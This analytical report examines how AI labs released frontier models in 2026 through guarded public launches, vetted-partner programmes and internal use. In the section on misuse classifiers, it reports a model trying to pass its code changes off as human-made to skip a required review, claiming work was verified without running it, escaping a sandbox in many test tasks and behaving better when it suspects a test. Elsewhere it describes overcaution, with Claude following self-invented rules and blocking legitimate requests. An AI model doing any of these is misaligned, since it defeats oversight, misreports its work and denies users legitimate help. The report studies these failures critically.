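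A lab can reduce false alarms by building a better classifier or by making the existing one more lenient. Suppose a more lenient setting cuts wrongful flags from 9,999 to about 4,500 but catches only 95% of harmful requests, so that five get through instead of one. Customers would see 55% fewer blocks. If the lab reported only that drop, readers could not tell whether safety had suffered.

### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

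The classifier that Anthropic added after the June order made false alarms more common when Fable 5 returned on 1 July. From August, the company moved to reduce them.

The first change was in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's own tests. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom. Requests about life sciences research and development still went to an Opus model.

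Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a 75% cut in the price of rereading text the model had already processed, along with new data options. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimated that a typical workload would cost 25% less, and said that cybersecurity safeguards would intervene around 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its coding tool.

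Part of that drop came from a change in the rules. Anthropic now let anyone use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, though not to write the code that exploits them. In June the Amazon researchers had mostly obtained a list of minor, known flaws, and less than three months later Anthropic offered that kind of help as an ordinary feature. Anthropic could justify both positions, because defenders need to find flaws and the June jailbreak had also produced one working demonstration of an attack. Still, the change suggests that the June restrictions were stricter than the danger required.

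The safeguards continued to reduce Fable 5.1's performance somewhat. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, it scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, which is the same model, scored 60.9%. Anthropic said in the system card that it had kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for the weaker Opus 5, whose safeguards were less likely to trigger.

#### What the 55% measures

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the cybersecurity and biology safeguards made it possible to offer the model to all users. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%.

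TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes the 55% cybersecurity figure as a fall in unnecessary blocks. It cites a request to log in to a cloud server, which Fable 5.1 had diverted as high-risk although Fable had set up the account itself. Help Net Security's account mentions only blocks, without saying whether they were wrongful. If attackers are as rare as in the earlier example, nearly all blocks are wrongful and the distinction hardly matters for customers. It does matter for safety, since a more lenient classifier would reduce justified blocks as well as wrongful ones.

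Anthropic says that the 5.2 safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1. Nobody outside the company has published a test of that claim or of the reported 55% reduction in false positives. The figure comes from early testing on three Anthropic products, and Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, cautions that it does not tell users how likely a particular request is to be blocked. He also mentions an independent evaluation in which a defensive request, for a plan to harden an application, triggered the fallback.

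| | Fable 5 (9 June) | Fable 5.1 (1 September) | Fable 5.2 (9 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Broad block on offensive work | Finding flaws allowed; exploits and penetration testing blocked | Exploits and penetration testing still blocked |
| Biology | Most requests blocked | Everyday questions allowed; research blocked | Most research still blocked |
| Model that answers blocked requests | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology | The same |
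| Anthropic's claim about blocks | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | About 60% fewer in cybersecurity than Fable 5 | About 55% fewer overall than Fable 5.1 |
| Data | 30 days' storage for all | 30 days, with exemptions for eligible businesses | The same, with customer-held storage in private testing |
| Price per million tokens, in and out | $10 and $50 | $10 and $50, with cheaper rereading | $8 and $40 |

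Anthropic also relaxed its data rule. Under a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a business keeps its prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, where automated checks run on them, and by default the customer does any human review. In November Anthropic was still testing this privately with companies such as Stripe and Salesforce. Until the system is ready for them, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention. In June Anthropic had wanted the data from everyone, so either it now trusts these customers to be low-risk or it was unwilling to lose them.

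#### The sabotage accusation returns

Anthropic disclosed a new limit on Fable 5.2's AI research skills. During training, the company held back gains in areas such as speeding up the code that runs on AI chips and improving the design of language models. It says the model performs about as well as Opus 5.5 in those areas.

In late November users again accused Anthropic of sabotage. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who also does contract work for Anthropic, said Claude tried to spoil AI research at every stage. He built a tool to keep his own work away from it. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesman, replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research. He admitted that it had done so for the first two days after Fable 5's launch and called this a mistake. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam,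 2026) reports that the company blamed some of the recent complaints on overcaution. According to Arbus, Claude sometimes keeps following rules that it made up earlier in a long task, and so does Opus 5.5, which did not have the training change.

The evidence for deliberate sabotage is weak. Much of it is Claude apologising when a user confronts it. Drew Breunig, another founder, pointed out that chatbots nearly always apologise, even when they were right. But he also thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people who work at the frontier. The hidden limit lasted two days, but five months later it still made an innocent explanation harder to believe.

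### GPT-6 Astra's route to the public

OpenAI moved more slowly with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity, so it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It announced the two-week training pause on 18 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

Two days later OpenAI began the rollout with a limited set of organisations, and said that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow over the coming days. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking. OpenAI restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen that group through a programme called Daybreak.

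The sequence shows that a lab can give a model its own highest danger rating and still sell it to the public the same week. OpenAI argues that the rating describes the model without the safeguards included in the public version. The same reasoning is behind Fable 5, and it is sound only as long as the safeguards hold. OpenAI had at least spent August tightening its internal controls. But early customers had only the lower figure for Astra's unrequested attacks from OpenAI's system card, because AISI published its higher figures more than three weeks after the rollout began.

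The two companies also treat blocked users differently. Astra's refusal is clear but leaves a legitimate user without an answer, while Fable's fallback provides an answer but causes some confusion about which model wrote it.

### The case for selling to everyone

The obvious reason to launch a model publicly is revenue. Training a frontier model is expensive, and a lab can charge far more customers for a public model than for one limited to a few hundred vetted organisations. If Anthropic's figure is right, 95% of sessions run without a fallback, so the safeguards rarely matter for most of those customers.

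Many of the benefits also lie outside the dangerous areas. Anthropic reported in its launch post that Stripe, a payments company, had used Fable 5 to migrate a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team over two months. The investment firm Millennium used Fable 5.1 to explain a rare crash that had puzzled its engineers for years. Anthropic selected these success stories, but they involve ordinary engineering, and a programme limited to security specialists would have kept the model from many firms with similar problems.

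The commercial advantage can shrink quickly, though. In July Anthropic released Opus 5, which was cheaper than Fable 5, better at many tasks and not subject to the retention rule, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic now recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. A lab should therefore consider how much a top model with heavy safeguards will earn before one with fewer safeguards overtakes it.

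Wider use also brings outside scrutiny. Within two days of the launch, Amazon's researchers had reported a weakness that Anthropic's own testing had missed, and users exposed the over-blocking and the hidden limit almost immediately. But safeguards can also hinder that scrutiny. Several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

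### How a public launch goes wrong

Jailbreaks are the best-known failure, and the June order showed that even a narrow one can end a launch. Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the released model's answers, is harder to detect. Once the rival has collected enough answers, closing its accounts doesn't undo what it learned, and it can release its model without any safeguards. Fable 5.1 made distillation harder by preventing new API accounts from editing Claude's earlier turns while keeping the record of its reasoning, a known way to extract that reasoning. Anthropic extended the restriction to all API accounts with Fable 5.2 and says that its techniques cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If so, a distiller would need ten to a hundred times the effort to collect the same amount, though a well-funded one might still do it.

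Misuse classifiers also do little to stop a model from misbehaving on a harmless task. According to iTnews, the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says the model once tried to rewrite its code changes so that they appeared to come from the human operator, which would have avoided a required second review. The model also reported work as "verified end-to-end" without running it.

Later versions did much better on one such measure. Anthropic placed its models in a weakened sandbox with more than 1,800 tasks, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Each Fable version uses the same model as a Mythos version, so the public was using the model with the 39% rate all summer. Some of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they suspect a test,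 since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 say they suspect they are being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

The last kind of failure is users losing access to the model altogether. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to subscribers at no extra cost from 9 to 22 June, but nobody could use it for ten of those fourteen days.

### Preparing to withdraw a model within hours

A lab launching a successor should plan for the 90 minutes' warning a source at Anthropic described in June, and have the following ready before the first customer signs up.

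- **A switch that someone has tested.** The lab should name the people who can order a shutdown, including at night and at weekends. The switch must also work on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, where the lab depends on another company's staff. The system that sends flagged requests to a fallback can serve as the switch if the lab can set it to divert everything.
- **A customer notice.** Anthropic's notice in June apologised and said that the company was working to restore access. A better draft would name the affected models, the time of the shutdown, the substitute, the effect on bills and the next update. It should also cover unfinished work. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can run engineering projects for days with hundreds of helper agents, and an abrupt stop could leave a customer's software half converted. The lab should save the state of such jobs so that another model or a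 person can finish them.
- **A substitute model.** In June Opus 4.8 was the natural choice because the order did not cover it. The best substitute is not necessarily the second-strongest model, since an order that covered everything above a certain level of ability could catch that one as well. The lab also needs enough computers to serve all its customers on the substitute at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that customers who use the programming interface must set up the fallback themselves, so a lab should press them to do so and to try their software on the weaker model in advance.
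- **Contract terms.** The contract should let the lab suspend a model immediately when a government orders it, and say what happens to prepaid credits, long-term commitments and promises about uptime. It should require business customers to tell their own users that the model may disappear. It should also settle what happens to stored data during a shutdown, because a 30-day deletion clock may run out while investigators still want the records. Large customers will want a right to leave if the suspension lasts, and the lab should agree on a period now instead of arguing about it during a crisis.
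- **Checks on nationality.** Anthropic sells a service that processes requests only on American computers, but that would not have helped in June, because the order turned on who the user was. A lab could ask business customers to declare in advance whether only US citizens and permanent residents will use the model, and group their accounts accordingly. The declaration has to cover contractors and anyone who reaches the model through the customer's own software.

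Suppose a lab has 1,000 business customers and 300 have made that declaration. Under an order like the June one, the lab could move the other 700 to the substitute and ask the government whether the 300 may continue. It should still be able to cut off all 1,000, since officials may not accept unverified declarations and a single false one could mean an unlicensed export. Customers may dislike being asked about nationality, and their lawyers will need to check privacy and employment law before the companies question their staff. For a consumer app with millions of users, reliable checks would probably be too slow and intrusive, so the realistic plan is to move everyone to the weaker model.

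## Restricted access for vetted partners

A lab can vet a few hundred organisations, but it cannot realistically check the nationality and purpose of everyone who uses a consumer app. Restricted access therefore lets it offer partners a stronger model, or one with fewer safeguards, than it would sell to the public, and cut off one partner without affecting the rest. Before it starts, the lab has to decide who qualifies, who approves them, what they may do, how to monitor them and when to let more people in.

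Anthropic faced these choices in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The company said that only the most skilled human researchers were better than the model at finding and exploiting software flaws (Quartz, 2026). According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a technical document about a model, in this case 244 pages long, without putting the model on sale. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that organisations could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model, and offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work.

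Anthropic's early update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an attack that would let someone forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. Maintainers have since patched the flaw, but an attacker with the same model could have found it first.

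### Who qualifies

Anthropic began with organisations whose software many others depend on. The launch partners listed on its *Project Glasswing* page include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Roughly 50 organisations had access in the first weeks. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more from over 15 countries, including operators of power, water, healthcare and communications systems. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says each had to meet security requirements before getting access, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

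Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 organisations, more than the 111 the government had reportedly approved plus the roughly 50 Anthropic had added. The two counts may be from different dates, or one may include organisations that had not yet met the security requirements.

Even 200 is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expects to need such tools. In October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given security professionals less guarded versions of weaker Claude models. The merged programme covers Mythos 5.1 and, since November, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the programme's three tiers.

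| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Security teams and individual researchers | Testing firms and in-house teams whose main work is simulated attacks | Organisations with authority to test critical systems such as power grids |
| Permitted work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | The same on critical infrastructure, plus research into the most severe techniques |
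| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays | None |

Applicants need more evidence for the higher tiers. An independent researcher who wants Defense Access must show a government photo ID and describe their work, and may have to take a live selfie. An in-house red team, which attacks its own organisation to find weaknesses, must document the organisation's security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still qualify for Red Team Access if it is at least a year old and has two certified testers. For Specialized Access, an organisation must also explain what it cannot do in the tier below. Running a power grid is not enough on its own to qualify for Specialized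 Access, because Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most operators.

Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier without a new review for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Biologists apply through a separate programme, and approval for security work does not loosen the biology safeguards.

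### Who approves them

Anthropic decides on applications for the two lower tiers itself, but reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The government had a larger role in OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the model to a small preview at the government's request, with each customer approved individually. Reports also describe a call from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic. OpenAI launched the model publicly 13 days later, on 9 July.

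GPT-5.6's hacking ability probably explains the government's interest. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions, its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. It said Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. By its own figures, OpenAI was about to sell a model that roughly matched the one Anthropic had kept from the public.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the arrangement, but the company complied. A lab in this position cannot tell customers when they will get the product, and it has to give the government a list of its most important prospective customers. The process was harder for OpenAI to predict because agencies did not finish the framework for choosing trusted partners until August.

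The White House later said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, which does not necessarily contradict the reports that officials approved customers one by one. Officials could have vetted the preview's customers and still left the decision on a public launch to OpenAI. But OpenAI would have found it hard to treat a request as optional when it came from the department that had just taken two of a competitor's models offline.

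The best argument for involving officials is that they know things a lab does not. An intelligence agency is better placed than a software vendor to investigate a suspicion like the one about the South Korean telecoms company's ties to China. But requiring their approval gives officials a say in which companies get a commercial advantage, and they have no duty to explain a refusal.

A lab that chooses partners alone also has conflicts of interest. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its cloud division was a launch partner. Anthropic also declined to name the organisations it added in June. Published criteria would help with both problems. Anthropic now lists the documents that each kind of applicant needs, so an organisation it rejects can see what was missing and reapply after seven days. The government's framework remains secret, so an organisation that officials reject may never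 learn why. As a compromise, officials could have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to object to a named partner, with silence treated as consent. The lab would still choose its customers, and the government could still stop a dangerous one.

### What partners may do

The tiers differ mainly in how much the classifiers block. Anthropic tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage hacking exercises, with five attempts at each of ten challenges. With the public safeguards on, the classifiers stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they interrupted 46 and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they interrupted none and the model completed 34 (68%). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) compares that result with the 67.6% the model scored without safeguards.

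On this test, a Red Team customer effectively had an unguarded model. Classifiers still block some requests, such as deploying ransomware, and every tier bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. For most other work, Anthropic relies on choosing the right customers and monitoring what they do.

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, also separates defenders from professional attackers. On 10 August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that this model answered 95% of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or getting around a login. The version for Blue members answered 2%, and the public GPT-5.6 Sol 1.5%.

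Entry to the Blue tier was correspondingly easy. Max Justicz, an engineer who pursues security as a hobby, told Fernholz in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that he had joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence. An identity check reveals little about what someone intends, though this matters less if the tier adds almost nothing to the public model. But Justicz used Blue to find, in two hours, a severe flaw that could let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Blue may therefore help a determined amateur find a serious weakness even if it refuses nearly all requests for advanced attacks. Justicz says that OpenAI has since made it less useful for finding such flaws.

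#### Results without access to the model

A lab can also give customers the results of a model's work without letting them prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic applied this idea to its own code scanner, Claude Security, and began working with security companies to build Mythos into their products.

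The October programme turned the same idea into rules. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients. It may run Claude itself and deliver finished work that its staff have reviewed. It may also sell a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let the firm's customers prompt the model, since those customers would get access without being vetted.

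This approach can reach many more small organisations than direct access, because a hospital can buy a security product without employing anyone who could pass a red-team review. It is less useful to researchers, whose questions rarely fit a fixed task.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the evidence for it

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised security research, to selected Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity. The security teams of Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were already using it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

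Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes how OpenAI had tested the model on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. OpenAI's agents searched a version of the code from mid-October and flagged 2,308 possible flaws. They reproduced 1,724 of these, built working exploits for 1,169 and merged the overlapping ones into 948 distinct cases. Each would let an ordinary user who could already run programs on a machine take full control of it. OpenAI says that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. The search cost about $1.21 million in computing, or roughly $1,300 per case.

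Kernel developers have confirmed part of this. OpenAI sent them reports and proposed patches for the most critical flaws, and within ten days the main version of the kernel had fixes for 61, with 43 more patches waiting. Those fixes are better evidence than the headline number because people outside the company had to accept them, but they do not show that all 588 flaws are real or new. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying CyberScoop, says the owners had patched everything OpenAI reported, which is hard to reconcile with 61 fixes. Mozilla gave another outside judgement, rating 81 of the Firefox flaws the model found as high severity.

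The evidence that the model stays within its instructions is weaker. OpenAI tested its two specialised models without the safety instructions it normally adds. It says GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its limits in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. But these are OpenAI's own tests, and it trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in. Such training may reduce one familiar kind of violation without reducing others as much.

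The UK's AI Security Institute found far more overstepping when it ran its own exercises on Astra, the model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based. This does not refute the 0.07% figure, because the tests were different and GPT-6 Cyber has had further training, but it shows how much such a rate depends on the test. A cautious customer should wait for outsiders to test GPT-6 Cyber itself.

Outside evidence for the model's hacking ability is also indirect. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither solved any of the hardest set. Astra's gain makes a large improvement in GPT-6 Cyber plausible. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI credits the benchmark to researchers at UC Berkeley, who worked with OpenAI and other labs,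 though some coverage calls it OpenAI's own.

### How labs monitor partners, and how access leaks

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, partners' traffic falls under the same 30-day storage rule as Fable's, although some organisations are exempt. Every organisation must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and that it replaces the keys its programs use to reach the model at least every seven days. From 15 December, Defense Access bans long-lived keys. The higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Attestation costs less than inspection, but a careless partner may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

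OpenAI uses similar controls. Individual Daybreak members have needed a physical security key since 1 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must by default come from networks that OpenAI has approved, so a stolen password alone does not give access.

Anthropic learned early that a list of trusted partners does not cover everyone who can reach a model. On 7 April, the day it announced Glasswing, members of a private Discord group got into Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web reported that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

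The group had apparently not used the model for attacks, and Anthropic said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. But the intruders were still using Mythos Preview when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, two weeks after they got in. They got in through a vendor's environment, and the published accounts do not attribute the leak to a Glasswing partner. Even perfect vetting of partners might therefore not have prevented it. Allowing access only from approved networks, and keeping contractors' accounts away from unreleased models, would have done more.

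Some leaks are close to inevitable in a programme of this size. Suppose 200 organisations each have 25 approved users, and each user has a one in 1,000 chance per year of exposing their access through carelessness, theft or a bribe. The lab should expect about five leaks a year, with a less than 1% chance of having none. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, but the real risk would have to be far lower for the lab to rely on vetting alone. The lab therefore needs to notice quickly when the activity on an account stops looking like its owner's, which is the best reason for storing the traffic.

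### When access widens

On 2 June Anthropic said it could not offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone until it had safeguards that were both strong and precise, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. A week later it launched Fable 5 with classifiers that it said were not yet precise.

| Model | Restricted start | First users | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Glasswing partners | Never public; the guarded Fable 5 launched on 9 June |
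| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | Small group whose names OpenAI shared with officials | Public launch on 9 July |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Google's testers, trusted partners and governments | Developers and paying subscribers in mid-October |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Selected Daybreak Red customers | All approved Red customers, planned over the following weeks |

Google first released Gemini 4 Argon only through its Fairwind Program, which vets organisations and bars them from reselling or sharing access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. After two more weeks of testing, it opened Argon to developers and businesses worldwide. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reported that subscribers to Google's paid plans could use it too. People on the free plan could not. Google did not say publicly what the tests had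 to show before the wider release, so outsiders cannot tell whether Argon passed a demanding test or was simply released on a planned date.

Google kept the restricted programme after the wider launch. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that Google said it would admit hundreds of new partners to Fairwind and give vetted defenders a version of Argon with specialised cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar arrangements, with a more restricted model for the public and a less restricted one for approved security teams. These labs now offer restricted access as a permanent product as well as using it as a stage before launch.

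A short restricted period, such as two weeks, may be enough for partners to spot an embarrassing failure, but it gives them little time to repair their own software. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch after someone had confirmed it and told the maintainers.

### Whether defenders got a head start

In April Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. Within a month, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) questioned this estimate because of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 went on public sale 93 days after the Glasswing announcement. Its public version refused nearly all advanced hacking requests, so attackers did not get its full hacking ability that day. Still, Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor lasted about as long as the 90 days the software industry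 customarily gives maintainers before publishing a flaw.

Partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated critical or high severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners. There were only 33 reports, and the organisations classified their findings in different ways. Partners with impressive results may also have been more willing to report them, which would make the fivefold estimate too high.

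Finding flaws protects users only if the flaws are then fixed. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since most of the 90-day disclosure periods were still running. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, security specialist Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

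By November, Anthropic had less reason to blame the low number of fixes on a lack of time. The security firm VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 reported findings, of which only 217 were marked "fixed". Since September, the company had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also counted 1,654 duplicates and noted that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

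Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, is too harsh in presenting the 217 as the result of the whole project. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. The ledger appears to cover Anthropic's scans of open-source code and omit most of what partners repaired in their own products. It may also miss maintainers' unannounced fixes. VulnCheck's evidence is strong for open-source software but limited for the large companies that made up much of Glasswing.

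Anthropic partly agrees with its critics. On 8 October, it admitted that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" while announcing free scans for open-source projects and help for operators of critical infrastructure (Anthropic, 2026).

There are some signs of improvement elsewhere. Linux creator Linus Torvalds wrote in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true". The ITPro article that quotes him, *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*, also cites Google figures showing that monthly disclosures of flaws had more than doubled since the start of the year. The number of flaws that attackers exploited had risen similarly. These figures do not suggest that defenders are getting ahead of attackers, though they also do not show whether AI models caused the rise in attacks.

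#### Large firms and volunteers

Early access most benefits companies that have engineers to act on the findings. Anthropic reported that customers using Claude Security with an older public model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It explained that these businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. Some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough.

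The argument for starting with large firms is that everyone who uses their products benefits from a repair. A fix to Windows or Firefox reaches millions of people who have never heard of Glasswing, whereas a small company that repairs its internal software mostly helps itself. This is a good argument for choosing makers of shared software, large or small, but a weaker one for choosing security companies, which can sell their early knowledge. By the same reasoning, volunteers who maintain open-source software should have been among the first to get access. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits to groups that secure such software. The credits pay for more work by Claude, but the volunteers also need time to review that work.

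#### Partners outside the United States

Glasswing had international partners before the June order. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Ten days later the order cut off access to Mythos 5, and foreign partners waited longer than approved American partners to get it back. A hospital network in an allied country could lose its best tool for finding security flaws because of a jailbreak in a different product.

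The published criteria for the current programme do not include citizenship. Individuals can prove their identity with a national identity card, which the United States does not issue, so Anthropic evidently expects foreign applicants. The top tier is different because the US government takes part in each review. If a European grid operator wants the least restricted version to test its own network, American officials help decide whether to grant access. They may well approve, but the operator would have to describe its most sensitive testing to a foreign government, and it could still lose access later in a dispute between Washington and the lab.

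US government agencies did not always get access first either. Tech Brew (2026) reported in April that a random Discord group had got Mythos before CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks.

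## Internal use only, and withholding a model

A lab that keeps a model for its own staff has no customers to vet, or to cut off when a government changes its rules. It gives up the income from selling the model but can still use it, and for a frontier lab the most valuable use may be building the next model.

### What staff do with an unreleased model

Much of the work is ordinary programming. By early summer Claude was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and people could no longer review the code as fast as Claude wrote it. Anthropic compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the overall speed.

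Models also run experiments and help to train other models. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had for the first time given other models a significant role in supervising a training run. OpenAI's tests of research ability suggest what other work it hopes to hand over. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes them from the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. In one test, the model reads the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment to find why it failed. In another, it tries to write a small program that does a calculation on OpenAI's own chips faster than an existing program. A third measures how much it can cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy.

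thezvi calls the gain on the third test a huge jump. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI sold after rating it High for AI self-improvement. Staff do not always use the strongest model, though. Many OpenAI employees work by default with the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### How much faster the research goes

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives figures on how much of the company's AI research Claude does. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the model does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role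 in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's admission that labs have no standard way to measure AI's share of R&D work and that AI systems helped judge work AI had done. The index also counts work rather than results, so a lab could hand a quarter of its tasks to a model and gain little speed if the remaining tasks were the ones limiting its progress.

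METR, the research organisation that had tested Fable 5.1, tried to measure the speed directly. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that the company was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain overall and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

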